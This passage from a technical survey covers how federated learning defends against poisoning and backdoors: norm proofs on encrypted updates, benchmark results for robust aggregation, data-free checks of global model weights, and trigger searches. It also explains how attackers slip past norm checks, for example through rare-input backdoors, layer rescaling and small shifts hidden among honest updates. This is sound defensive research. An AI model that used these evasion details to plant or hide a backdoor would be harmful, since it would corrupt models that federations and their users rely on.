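Smaller groups also waste fewer honest updates. The privacy risk in *SAFELearning* is lower than the signal-to-noise ratios suggest, because the server sees only leading digits and doesn't know who belongs to a group. At any group size in the table, a malicious update of length 1 leaves the length of the sum unchanged, so comparing lengths catches little besides enlarged updates.

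### Proving a norm bound on encrypted updates

A server that sees only encrypted updates could in principle run Krum or the median using general-purpose cryptography, but Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) consider the overhead prohibitive. In *RoFL*, they instead have each client prove that its update is within a norm bound, which is much simpler to check.

They first tested such a bound against backdoors, on handwritten digits and small photographs. A suitable bound completely stopped a single client from planting a backdoor in one round with an enlarged update. An attacker who took part in every round did better only with rare inputs, reaching a 50% success rate after 75 rounds with European-style sevens and after 500 rounds with aeroplanes in one airline's colours. The rate stayed below 10% for common inputs, such as green cars or ordinary sevens. *SAFELearning* assumes that even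 a patient attacker has to enlarge its updates, but this experiment shows that the assumption fails for rare inputs.

The bound also has to shrink during training, because honest updates get shorter as the model improves. Lycklama and colleagues suggest that clients report the lengths of their updates and that the server set the bound at 1.5 times the median. If the median falls from 1 to 0.3, the bound falls from 1.5 to 0.45. A bound fixed at 1.5 would then let an attacker send an update five times the median length. False reports can't push the median outside the honest range unless at least half the clients lie.

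In RoFL, each client commits to every entry of its update and to the square of every entry. It then proves in zero knowledge that the squares add up to less than B². It must also prove that each entry is small, because the arithmetic is modular. With a modulus of 1,000, an entry of 100 squares to 10,000, which counts as 0, so a huge update could pass the test on the sum.

For an update with 262,000 parameters, the server needs 19 to 20 seconds to verify one client's proofs and add its commitments to the sum. This time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so with the running example's million parameters and 100 clients, the same server would need about two hours per round. It can split the work among more machines, or it can check the proofs while clients train in the next round, though it may then have to undo a round if a proof fails.

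A faster version limits an update's largest entry instead of its length and checks only a random sample of entries, which the server chooses after the client has committed to all of them. If 0.5% of the entries exceed the limit, a sample of about 3,700 misses all of them once in 100 million times. This reduces the server's time to 3 seconds per client. But an attacker who exceeds the limit in 100 of a million entries would escape detection 69% of the time. Limiting the entries also limits the length only loosely. If each of a million entries may be as large as 0.01, an update can have a length of 10.

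*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) addresses another weakness. In RoFL, a malicious client can spoil the sum with inconsistent masks, forcing the server to abandon the round. In Armadillo, each client encrypts its update with a short key, proves that it did so correctly and that the update is within bounds, and splits the key among a committee of clients. The server drops any client whose proof fails. The committee adds up its shares of the remaining keys, which lets the server decrypt the sum but no single update.

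This takes three exchanges of messages, compared with 9 to 13 for the most similar earlier system that can also finish despite such disruption. In a simulation with 1,000 clients, an aggregation took 37 to 55 seconds, compared with at least 203 to 341 seconds for the earlier system. Most of the difference came from waiting for slow clients.

| | RoFL, bound on length | RoFL, sampled entries | Armadillo, both bounds |
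|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 262,000 | 262,000 | About 16,000 |
| Client's time | 157 s (514 s on a weaker machine) | 9 s | 15 s |
| Server's time per client | 19–20 s | 3 s | 0.015 s |
| Upload per client | 75 MB | 51 MB | 0.66 MB |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because the models and computers differ. Armadillo's server verifies many clients' proofs together, which explains part of its advantage. If computing time kept growing in proportion to model size, a round in the running example would take the server about a minute and a half, but each client about 15 minutes. Ma and colleagues designed the system for small models and chose its encryption settings for at most about 16,000 parameters. Their tests also use a committee of 512 clients, which would be more than half of the federation in the running example.

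Armadillo's privacy proof applies only if the server follows the protocol. RoFL claims to protect privacy against a malicious server too, but Ma and colleagues point out that it gives no formal proof.

### How reliable the tests are

Most defences look effective in the paper that introduces them. Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defences against 15 attacks under the same conditions, with two datasets, two training algorithms and both similar and dissimilar client data. The table gives their averages for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which the model was about 95% accurate without an attack.

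| Rule | Accuracy under model poisoning | Attack success rate under data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 76.7% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 75.6% |
| Median | 72.5% | 42.4% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 29.1% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 18.8% |

Krum resisted backdoors fairly well, but under model poisoning it was less accurate than plain averaging, so a defence chosen for the wrong attack can be worse than none. Norm clipping hardly reduced the success of data poisoning. This fits Lycklama and colleagues' results, because poisoned data can produce a harmful update of normal length, and every client in this benchmark took part in every round.

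FLTrust did best on both measures, but the server's clean data came from the same distribution as the clients' data. An evaluator who had such data could test the model on it directly.

The defences worked much less well when clients' data were dissimilar. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for such data. Under model poisoning, only FLTrust kept an average accuracy of around 80%, while the next best defences averaged about 66%.

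Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers to examine how researchers test defences. They identified six common weaknesses and ran experiments to measure the effect of each.

| Weakness | How common | Effect in their experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Easy data | About 30% used only MNIST | With a trimmed mean, an attack cost less than 1% of accuracy on MNIST but up to 50% on photographs |
| Similar data on every client | About 50% | With a trimmed mean, accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 59% as the clients' data became less alike |
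| A slow training algorithm | About 40% | An attack cut accuracy from 96% to 81% with the slow algorithm, but only from 98% to 96% with federated averaging |
| No test on a large fleet of devices | 76% | With about 300,000 clients, an attack had no effect on the plain average if less than 2% were malicious |
| Weak attacks | About 40% | FLDetector missed most malicious clients when the attack targeted it |
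| No results for individual clients | 96% | After an attack, most clients had lower accuracy than the overall figure of 66% |

Of these weaknesses, easy data and weak attacks make a defence look stronger than it is. A slow algorithm or an implausibly large share of attackers exaggerates the damage attacks do without a defence, which makes the defence look more necessary than it is.

FedMAST's tests avoid several of these problems, since they include photographs, FEMNIST and an attack aimed at the method. But malicious clients took part in every round once the attack began, and the federation had only 100 clients. Subramanian and colleagues also do not report accuracy for individual clients, which matters particularly because FedMAST rejects so many honest updates.

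### Honest clients with unusual data

Screening rules treat unusual updates as suspicious, so the honest clients they harm most are those with unusual data. In the five-client example, Multi-Krum excluded client 4. FLTrust gave it about 10% of the total weight, compared with the 25% it would get in a plain average of the four honest clients. Norm clipping left its update unchanged.

If the same clients lose their updates round after round, the global model learns little from them. In Subramanian and colleagues' six main experiments, FedMAST rejected 13.5% of honest updates overall, but 69.2% of those from the five worst-affected groups of client data. These groups supplied only 6.5% of honest updates but accounted for a third of all wrongful rejections. In the main experiment with the LGA attack, FedMAST rejected 23.8% of honest updates. In further tests of the same attack with less similar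 client data, it rejected 24% to 29% overall and 82% to 93% of those from the five worst-affected groups.

An operator may not be able to predict which clients screening will harm. In one experiment, the five most frequently rejected clients had a mix of labels much like everyone else's. Ordinary accuracy fell only from 95.7% to 95.3%, but that overall score can't show whether the model became worse for those five.

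A federation can monitor this by recording how often it rejects each client and comparing the model's accuracy on frequently and rarely rejected clients. It should not treat rejection as proof of an attack. If one of the 100 clients in a round is malicious and the server rejects it along with 13.5% of the 99 honest ones, about 13 of the 14 rejected clients are honest.

Better measurements may reduce these errors, but Lycklama and colleagues argue that some of the conflict is unavoidable. A model has to learn from rare examples to work for people with unusual data, and attackers use the same ability to plant backdoors that affect rare inputs. A rule strict enough to block everything that only one client teaches the model would also block what an honest client could teach it about a rare disease found only in that client's records.

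## Inspecting the global model's parameters without client data

Screening requires access to updates or group sums, which many evaluators never get. An evaluator who has only the global model, or the sequence of global models from successive rounds, can still run checks that need no client data. These range from checks that find outright faults in a fraction of a second to searches for hidden triggers that can take more than a day.

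### Shapes, impossible values and normalisation statistics

The evaluator can start by checking the model file's layer names, layer dimensions and total number of parameters against the published architecture. An unexpected layer at the front is a warning sign, because a malicious server can use one to recover clients' images.

The next check is for non-finite values. Computers store the result of an operation such as 0/0 as "not a number", or NaN, and any sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN. If one of 100 clients returns a NaN for some parameter, the plain average for that parameter becomes NaN, and the model's outputs usually do too. Secure aggregation uses whole numbers, so a sum that is too large comes out as a wrong number instead of a NaN. In the earlier example with a modulus of 1,000, values from 500 to 999 stand for negative numbers, so a true sum of 600 would come out as −400.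 This looks like an ordinary value, so the evaluator can notice the error only as a sudden jump from the previous round.

Many networks also contain normalisation layers, which subtract a stored mean from each value and divide by the square root of a stored variance. A variance cannot be negative, and one near zero can make the layer's outputs far too large. If the file contains 0.0001 where the true variance is 1, the outputs are 100 times too large.

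Averaging can also produce a variance that looks normal but is wrong. Suppose two clients with equal amounts of data have means of 0 and 4 in some layer, each with a variance of 1. The server averages these to a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. The combined data actually has a variance of 5, because each client's mean lies 2 away from the common mean, so the layer divides by a standard deviation of 1 when it should divide by about 2.2. An evaluator can check for this by running public inputs through the model and comparing the mean and variance in each layer with the stored values. A mismatch suggests the fault but doesn't prove it, since the public inputs may differ from the clients' data.

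### Comparing successive global models

An evaluator with the whole sequence can subtract each global model from the next. The result is the step dₜ = wₜ₊₁ − wₜ, which under federated averaging equals the round's aggregate. Three measurements describe it:

- the length of the step, ‖dₜ‖
- the cosine between the step and the one before it
- the length of the change in each layer

No fixed limit suits any of these measurements for long, because steps shrink as the model improves and layers differ from one another. In an experiment with ten clients, *Federated Learning with Projected Trajectory Regularization* (2023) tracked four convolutional layers and found the largest norm in the fourth layer at the start of training and in the second near the end. The evaluator should therefore compare each layer's measurements with their own recent values. FedMAST's score, which measures how many scaled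 median absolute deviations (MADs) a value lies from the median, can compare rounds as well as clients. The following example uses the median and MAD of rounds 1 to 9 to check whether round 10 is unusual.

| Round | Length of step | Cosine with previous step | Change in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.058 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.060 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.055 |
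| 5 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.057 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.052 |
| 7 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.054 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.050 |
| 9 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.210 |
| Median of rounds 1–9 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.055 |
| MAD of rounds 1–9 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Score of round 10 | 4.0 | −2.7 | 35 |

With a threshold of 3, the overall length is mildly suspicious and the cosine passes. The last layer gives a much clearer signal, because the other layers changed normally and made the jump look smaller in the overall figures. In the running example, one client could cause this jump by sending an update of length 20 that changes only the last layer. If the server clipped that update to a length of 1, the last layer's change would rise only from about 0.050 to 0.051, which is well within the normal range.

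A high score is a reason to examine the round's logs or to repeat the round from the previous model with other clients, but it is weak evidence of an attack because false alarms are common. If the evaluator computes 22 scores per round for 500 rounds, and the scores follow a normal distribution, about 30 of the 11,000 will be above 3 or below −3 by chance. The actual number would be higher, because nine rounds give only a rough estimate of the MAD.

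Legitimate changes to the training also cause alarms. The server may lower the learning rate, or the clients available at a given hour may hold different data. Some aggregation rules deliberately change the model's length. The rule in *Revisiting Weighted Aggregation in Federated Learning with Neural Networks* (2023) multiplies the averaged parameters by a factor that the server learns. For a model of length 50, a factor of 0.99 alone produces a step of length 0.5, nearly twice the usual step length in the table.

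The noise added for differential privacy can make these comparisons useless. At the noise level calculated earlier for 100 clients, every step has a length of about 37. Even an aggregate of length 1, the most that clipping allows, would lengthen the step by only about 0.01.

### Why raw norms mislead

The length of a layer's weights, or of a change in them, does not determine how much the layer affects the model's output. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the model's output unchanged for every input.

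The smallest example has one weight before the ReLU and one after it.

| | First weight | Second weight | Output for an input of 2 | Length of the weights | Output after adding 0.1 to the second weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.04 | 3.6 |
| Rescaled | 30 | 0.05 | 3 | 30.0 | 9 |

The two networks behave identically, although one has a parameter vector ten times as long as the other's. The last column is more worrying for an evaluator who monitors step lengths, because a step of length 0.1 raises the output by 0.6 in the original network and by 6 in the rescaled one. A dishonest server could rescale the layers once, explain the resulting jump in the parameters as maintenance, and then make harmful changes with steps of ordinary length.

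Dividing each layer's change by that layer's length removes the effect of rescaling. In the table, the same step changes the second weight by 20% in the original network and by 200% in the rescaled one. Ordinary training doesn't rescale layers suddenly, so raw lengths can still be used to compare neighbouring rounds of one honest run, but they work poorly for comparing models from different runs.

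### Weight spectra and weighted alpha

None of these checks measures whether the model is any good. Some researchers try to estimate quality from the shape of the weight matrices. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) did this for hundreds of published models in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, using a tool called WeightWatcher.

For a layer with an N × M weight matrix W, the tool computes the eigenvalues of WᵀW / N. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the layer stretches values in one particular direction. In an untrained network with random weights, a histogram of the eigenvalues forms a compact hump. Training usually adds a long tail of large eigenvalues, which Martin and colleagues attribute to correlations that the layer has learned from the data. They describe the tail with a power law, in which the density of eigenvalues of size u is

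ρ(u) ∝ u^(−α)

Each time u doubles, the density falls to a quarter if α = 2 and to a sixteenth if α = 4, so very large eigenvalues are much rarer with the higher α. The tool fits α by maximum likelihood for different starting points of the tail and keeps the starting point that gives the closest fit. According to the theory, a lower α means a better-trained layer. Values between 2 and 4 are typical of good models, while values far above 6 suggest that the layer has learned too little or that a power law doesn't describe it.

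To score a whole model, Martin and colleagues use weighted alpha, the average over its L layers of each exponent multiplied by the logarithm of the layer's largest eigenvalue:

α̂ = (1/L) · Σₗ αₗ · log u_max,ₗ

Suppose a model has two layers, one with α = 2.5 and a largest eigenvalue of 100, the other with α = 4 and a largest eigenvalue of 10. With base-10 logarithms, its weighted alpha is (2.5 × 2 + 4 × 1) / 2 = 4.5.

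Martin and colleagues compared this score with published accuracies for several families of image classifiers. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is −1 when a lower score always goes with higher accuracy and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated.

| Family | Models | Weighted alpha | Average log norm of the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | −0.93 | −0.79 |
| ResNet | 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
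| ResNet-1K | 19 | −0.89 | −0.79 |
| DenseNet | 4 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

These correlations are strong, but the simple norm did nearly as well, and the families consist mostly of deeper and shallower versions of one design. Weighted alpha also ranked two language models in the wrong order. OpenAI trained GPT2-small on more and better text than the original GPT, with the same number of layers, but its weighted alpha is 9.6, compared with 7.0 for the weaker GPT. Some of GPT's poorly trained layers had unusually small largest eigenvalues, which lowered its weighted alpha. The exponents alone ranked the two models correctly, because GPT had many more very large exponents.

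Weighted alpha also has the rescaling problem, because the largest eigenvalue depends on the scale of a layer, even though the exponent α doesn't. Multiplying the first layer in the two-layer example by 10 and dividing the second by 10 changes the largest eigenvalues to 10,000 and 0.1. Weighted alpha then falls from 4.5 to (2.5 × 4 − 4 × 1) / 2 = 3.0, although the model's outputs stay the same.

Newer models have weakened the evidence further. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), including Mahoney, repeated the comparison in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, using the weights that the torchvision library offered in May 2026. Across all image classifiers without dropout or transformer layers, the rank correlation between weighted alpha and accuracy was +0.53, so better models tended to have worse scores. The correlation had been −0.87 on the older weights from the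 2020 study. Wilson and colleagues suspect that developers have since tuned the published models so heavily that these measures no longer separate them.

### A free-energy measure of the final layer

Wilson and colleagues propose a different measure, the free energy, which comes from Bayesian statistics. They divide a network into its features, which are the values just before the final layer, and its final weight matrix W, which turns these features into one output per class. Good features make the training labels probable on average over many possible values of W. The free energy is the negative logarithm of that average probability, so lower is better.

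Computing it normally requires the training data. But if the model fits every training example exactly, and does so with the smallest possible final layer, W contains all the information needed about the features. The remaining terms depend only on the training labels and cancel when the evaluator compares two models trained on the same data. For m classes, with u₁ to uₘ for the eigenvalues of WᵀW, this leaves

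F = (λ / 2m) · Σ uᵢ − (1 / 2m) · Σ log uᵢ + ½ · log(2π / λ)

The constant λ expresses how small the weights were expected to be before training. Choosing the λ that minimises F, which is m / Σ uᵢ, simplifies the formula to

F = 1.42 + ½ · log(arithmetic mean of the uᵢ / geometric mean of the uᵢ)

The next table applies it to a model with four classes. The first three rows have the same arithmetic mean, 3.75.

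| Eigenvalues | Geometric mean | Free energy |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75, 3.75, 3.75, 3.75 | 3.75 | 1.42 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 2.83 | 1.56 |
| 0.1, 1, 4, 9.9 | 1.41 | 1.91 |
| 100, 200, 400, 800 | 283 | 1.56 |

The measure therefore gives a better score when the eigenvalues are similar in size. The last row shows that multiplying the whole layer by 10 multiplies every eigenvalue by 100 but leaves the measure unchanged, so this choice of λ avoids the rescaling problem.

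On the current torchvision models, free energy correlated with accuracy much better than weighted alpha did. The figures are Spearman rank correlations, and −1 is again ideal.

| Family | Weighted alpha | Free energy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 1.00 | −0.80 |
| DenseNet | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| RegNet | 0.33 | −0.92 |
| ResNet | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| ResNeXt | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| ShuffleNet | −0.20 | −0.80 |
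| Wide ResNet | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| All models without dropout or transformer layers | 0.53 | −0.71 |

The correlation disappeared for networks that use dropout before the final layer (0.00 overall) and for vision transformers (0.14). Dropout randomly switches off values during training, which may prevent the final layer from forming the patterns that the measure relies on. For language models, the correlation was −0.66 across six Pythia models and −0.77 across six Qwen3.5 models. Neither is significant at the 5% level, which requires a rank correlation of about 0.89 in magnitude for six models. Larger models in a series also tend to be more accurate, so counting parameters might have worked just as well.

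Following one model through training is also difficult. For image classifiers, recalculating λ at every checkpoint gave poor correlations. Wilson and colleagues obtained correlations above 0.9 by fixing λ at its value for the checkpoint with the lowest test error, but a federated evaluator lacks the test data needed to find that checkpoint.

Federated models also satisfy the assumptions poorly. Two global models from the same federation were trained on roughly the same data if the clients stayed the same, which is plausible for hospitals but less so for phones. The assumption of an exact fit is harder to meet. Each client's model may fit its own examples perfectly, but the average of the clients' final layers generally does not fit all clients' examples, and conflicting labels make an exact fit impossible.

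Differential privacy causes a more serious error. Independent noise in the final layer adds, on average, the same amount to every eigenvalue, which makes them more even. If the noise adds 3 to each eigenvalue in the third row of the example, they become 3.1, 4, 7 and 12.9, and the free energy improves from 1.91 to 1.50 even though the noise has made the model worse. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the lowest values belong to spectra like those of random weights, and that the measure cannot distinguish a trained model from an untrained one unless the evaluator already knows that the model fits its training data.

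### Predicting accuracy from weights

Researchers can train a second model to predict a network's accuracy from its weights, instead of deriving a measure from theory. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 120,000 small image classifiers, each with 4,970 parameters, on four datasets. They varied the training settings at random, so some networks worked well and many learned nothing.

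The predictor used the mean, the variance and five percentiles of each layer's weights, and the same seven statistics for its biases, which gives 56 numbers for a four-layer network. After learning from 15,000 networks trained on one dataset, it estimated the accuracy of other networks trained on that dataset with an R² between 0.984 and 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

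Part of this success comes from distinguishing networks that failed to train from those that learned. Among the networks trained on small photographs with two common optimisation methods, one group performed near chance and the other much better. The largest bias in the final layer was below 0.1 in every failed network and above 0.1 in all the others. Detecting failed training is useful, but it is much easier than distinguishing a model with 85% accuracy from one with 82%.

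The predictor did less well on unfamiliar models. When it had learned from one dataset and ranked networks trained on another, Kendall's correlation fell from between 0.85 and 0.93 to between 0.60 and 0.80. For larger ResNet models of three widths, the correlation was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32. The predicted accuracies were also inaccurate, because some datasets are harder than others. An evaluator could therefore use such a predictor to rank models, but not to certify that a model reaches 90% accuracy.

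Rescaling affects these predictions too. Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network by the same positive number leaves its accuracy unchanged, provided the biases change to match. Unterthiner and colleagues found that a predictor based on the full list of weights changed its estimate by less than 5 percentage points on average when they multiplied the weights by 2, 10 or 100, but by more than 11 points when they multiplied them by 0.1 or 0.001.

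To apply the method to the running example, an evaluator would have to train thousands of classifiers with a million parameters each, on data similar enough to the clients' for the results to apply to the global model. Even a perfect prediction of accuracy would not reveal a backdoor.

### Quality checks tested on federated models

The studies of spectra and weight statistics used models trained in the ordinary way, on data in one place. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Rounds*, tested a simpler measure on federated models. The server records how far the global model has moved from its starting point and calculates the relative change in that distance in each round r:

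δᵣ = ‖wᵣ − w₀‖  and  gᵣ = |δᵣ − δᵣ₋₁| / δᵣ₋₁

Training stops when g has stayed below a threshold, such as 1%, for ten rounds in a row. This rule was tested on medical images divided among 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round, and compared with stopping when validation loss or accuracy no longer improved.

| Task | Stopped by validation loss | Stopped by validation accuracy | Stopped by growth rate |
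|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 44.9% at round 29 | 47.2% at round 39 | 58.3% at round 79 |
| Colon tissue | 84.5% at round 50 | 88.6% at round 74 | 90.5% at round 93 |

The new rule gave better models here because it stopped training later. Even round 79 was too early to stop for skin lesions, since elsewhere in the paper plain federated averaging reached 66.1% with the same division of data.

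The rule may also depend more on the number of rounds than on the quality of the training. Suppose the model never settles and moves the same distance every round. If every step is perpendicular to all earlier ones, the distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of rounds, and the rule stops training at round 60. If all the steps point the same way, it stops training at round 111. Both stopping points in the table lie between these two rounds.

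Lee and colleagues also applied the rule to models that had failed because the learning rate was too high. These models classified no better than chance, and the rule, with a threshold of 10%, stopped their training after 14 to 44 rounds. This saves computing time, but it means a small growth rate can occur with either a good model or a useless one.

An earlier paper by the same group, *When to Stop Federated Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), replaced validation data with artificial images. Image generators produced chest X-rays from short descriptions of 14 conditions, and the server tested the global model on them after every round. With the best settings, plain federated averaging stopped at round 47, when the model was 0.03 percentage points less accurate than at its best round, 91. Across different divisions of the data, stopping early lowered accuracy by up to 2 percentage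 points.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because if 44 further rounds add only 0.03 points, many other stopping rounds would have done almost as well. The researchers also chose the best settings by comparing the results with real test images. With 20 or fewer images per condition, or with a rule that stopped at the first round without improvement, the stopping point was 20 to 75 rounds away from the best one. The experiment supports using artificial images to choose between rounds of one training run, but it doesn't show that accuracy on artificial X-rays matches accuracy on patients.

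### Searching for hidden triggers

Public or artificial inputs can also help an evaluator look for backdoors. The evaluator doesn't know the trigger, but can search for a small pattern that makes the model give the same answer whatever else is in the picture. The best-known method, Neural Cleanse, does this for each label t in turn. It looks for a pattern p and a mask m, which determines where the pattern covers the image, that minimise

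average over images x of loss(f((1 − m) · x + m · p), t) + μ · Σ |m|

The first term is small when the model assigns label t to the covered images. The second penalises large masks, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. Every label has a pattern that works, even if it is just a picture of the right object covering most of the image, but a much smaller pattern should work for a backdoored label.

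Suppose the search for a ten-class model returns masks of 62, 58, 65, 60, 9, 57, 63, 61, 66 and 59 pixels. The median is 60.5 and the MAD is 2.5, so the fifth label has a score of −13.9. The evaluator would suspect a backdoor that leads to this label and could inspect the nine-pixel pattern.

Neural Cleanse needs clean images, but later methods need fewer or none. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023) reconstructs triggers from one clean image. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) can start from random noise, which it adjusts to activate the model's internal neurons as strongly as possible, because backdoored models tend to have a few neurons that respond unusually strongly. *FREEEAGLE*, by Fu, Zhang and colleagues, uses no input image and instead optimises artificial values halfway through the network.

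A search over all possible pixel patterns can find meaningless noise that happens to fool the model, and clean models have such weaknesses too. Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025) point out in *DISTIL* that these searches guarantee nothing about the pattern they return. Their method guides the search with a pretrained image generator and needs no clean training images. It repeats the search for every pair of original and target labels, so ten classes require 90 searches and 200 classes require 39,800.

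Most of these methods need full access to the parameters because they calculate how each change to the input affects the output. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) only runs the model and observes its outputs. It searches families of possible triggers for one with a high attack success rate, guided by a smoothed version of that rate that reflects partial progress. The paper reports almost perfect detection across a wide range of attacks.

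Trigger searches have performed less well in independent comparisons. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested several older methods, but not DISTIL or DeBackdoor, on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean image classifiers. The table also includes their own method, DFBScanner. The times in the table are for a model that sorts small photographs into ten classes.

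| Method | Approach | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for small triggers on training images | 58% | 14% | 383 s |
| 2020 detector | Optimises noise images | 22% | 10% | 93 s |
| FreeEagle | Optimises values inside the network | 38% | 12% | 75 s |
| MM-BD | Searches from noise for a label the model favours by an unusual margin | 39% | 21% | 16 s |
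| BARBIE | Compares responses in the later layers | 88% | 59% | 177 s |
| DFBScanner | Examines the final layer's parameters | 97% | 1% | 0.001 s |

The paper gives a total of 45% for Neural Cleanse, but its results for the four datasets average 58%, the figure used here. Neural Cleanse found every backdoor on handwritten digits, where the trigger was always a simple patch, and missed many of the more complex triggers. Searching all the labels would take more than 24 hours with 200 classes.

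Error rates like these make a positive result hard to interpret. If 50 of 1,000 models contained a backdoor, Neural Cleanse would flag 29 of them, along with about 131 of the 950 clean models, so only 18% of its alarms would be correct. An evaluator who ran it after every round would get many false alarms.

DFBScanner avoids the search by looking for the effect of a backdoor on the final layer. A model's score for class i is wᵢ · f(x) + bᵢ, where f(x) are the features of the input, wᵢ the weights for that class and bᵢ its bias. If the trigger changes the features by δ, the target class t beats another class j on triggered inputs when

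(wₜ − wⱼ) · (f(x) + δ) + bₜ − bⱼ > 0

Training can achieve this by turning wₜ towards δ, lengthening wₜ or raising bₜ, and Yu and colleagues found that the combination of these changes varies with the architecture and trigger. A check that used only the average weight of each class detected 64% of the backdoors. DFBScanner therefore combines up to 62 statistics of the final layer into a score for each class and compares the pattern of scores with that of clean models.

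The method needs reference models, which is a weakness in a federation. Yu and colleagues chose the statistics and thresholds using 160 clean and 864 backdoored models with the same architectures and datasets as the models they tested. A federated evaluator would have to train these reference models on public data, and uneven client data could make a clean global model's final layer look unusual by comparison. Most of the test models also had attack success rates above 90% after training on data that was 10% poisoned, so weaker backdoors may be harder to detect.

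*Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) argues that general detectors for finished models are poorly suited to federated learning, because only the attacker knows the trigger. Backdoors with natural triggers are especially hard to find. For example, an evaluator who tests small patches will not find a backdoor that makes the model label green cars as birds. The evaluator would need pictures of green cars and a reason to test them.

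## What the aggregated parameters cannot show

A better trigger search would have found more of the backdoors in those comparisons, but even the best tools have limits. Adding up the updates destroys information about the clients. Much of the remaining information is too faint or ambiguous to support a conclusion, and cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are infeasible to detect.

### Different updates, same aggregate

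Suppose three clients each send an update for the same parameter. Updates of 1, 1 and 1 average to 1, as do updates of 3, 0 and 0, and updates of 300, −297 and 0. An evaluator who sees only the average cannot tell whether the clients agreed, one client made the whole change, or two made large changes that almost cancelled. A proof that the server added correctly would not distinguish these cases, because all three sets add up to 3.

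In the running example, the 100 updates in a round contain 100 million numbers, but the aggregate gives only one million equations. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) points out that hiding individual updates therefore prevents clients from being held accountable for what they contribute.

Sums over groups of clients can help trace an attack to particular clients. In *FedGT*, Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023) make the groups overlap, test each group's sum for signs of an attack and work out which clients could explain the results. Suppose the test is reliable, and clients 1, 2 and 4 form one group and clients 2, 3 and 5 another. If only the first group fails, client 1 or client 4 is malicious. If client 2 is malicious, both groups fail and none of the five clients can be ruled out.

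The overlap weakens privacy because the server can add and subtract the two sums. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that privacy depends on the smallest number of clients that any such combination can isolate. Here that number is three, so the five clients get only the privacy of secure aggregation among three.

Sums from different rounds can also distinguish the clients. Suppose three clients train in pairs, and each sends the same update every time. If their updates are 1, 1 and 1, every pair's sum is 2. If they are 3, 0 and 0, the sums are 3, 3 and 0, which reveals which client sent the 3. Kerkouche and colleagues used this principle with a known list of participants. Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021) showed in *Gradient Disaggregation* that a server can reconstruct the list from the sums, provided it knows how often each client took part in, say, every ten rounds. Platforms commonly collect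 such figures to monitor devices. The attack worked in settings with up to thousands of participants.

In the simplest version, the server must keep the global model fixed so that clients repeat their updates. If the updates vary, the server recovers only each client's average. A malicious update of length 1, sent in one of a client's 100 appearances, shifts that average by only 0.01. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, likewise inferred a ranking of participants by data quality and used it to detect misbehaviour. The server may therefore be able to describe a client's typical contribution from a long series of aggregates, but not from a single one.

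### A small shift among honest differences

Even an evaluator who only wants to detect an attack, not identify the attacker, may miss it, because honest updates differ from one another and this variation can conceal a small malicious shift. If the 100 honest updates in a round each deviate from their common trend by a length of 1, in independent directions, their average deviates by about 1/√100 = 0.1. Real updates come fairly close to this pattern. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) found that clients' updates were almost perpendicular on average, and that the length of their average fell with the square root of the number of clients.

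One attacker with a norm bound of 1 adds at most 0.01. If this shift is at right angles to the honest deviation, the total length is

√(0.1² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.1005

This is an increase of half a percent. If the lengths of honest updates vary by 10%, the length of their average varies by about 1% from round to round, so an evaluator would not notice the increase. Even half a percent is an overestimate, because the attacker replaces an honest client. With 99 honest deviations and one malicious update, all perpendicular, the length is still 0.1.

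An evaluator who knew the direction of the same shift would easily detect it. The entry-by-entry multiplication used for membership inference would give a signal of 0.01 from the attacker and noise of only about 0.0001 from honest deviations, which are spread over a million directions. Even a poor guess at the direction, with a cosine of 0.1 to the true one, would give a signal of 0.001, ten times the noise.

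An evaluator who suspects a particular backdoor could in principle train it into a copy of the model, then test the aggregate for the resulting change in parameters. Without a suspected backdoor, the evaluator has no particular direction of change to test for. Searching for the direction with the largest signal doesn't work, because that is always the direction of the aggregate, whether or not there was an attack.

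These figures also overstate how well the evaluator can detect an attack, because they assume that honest updates spread evenly over all million directions. Clients learning the same task tend to change the model in similar ways. If their deviations occupy fewer directions and the attacker chooses one of these, the signal weakens quickly.

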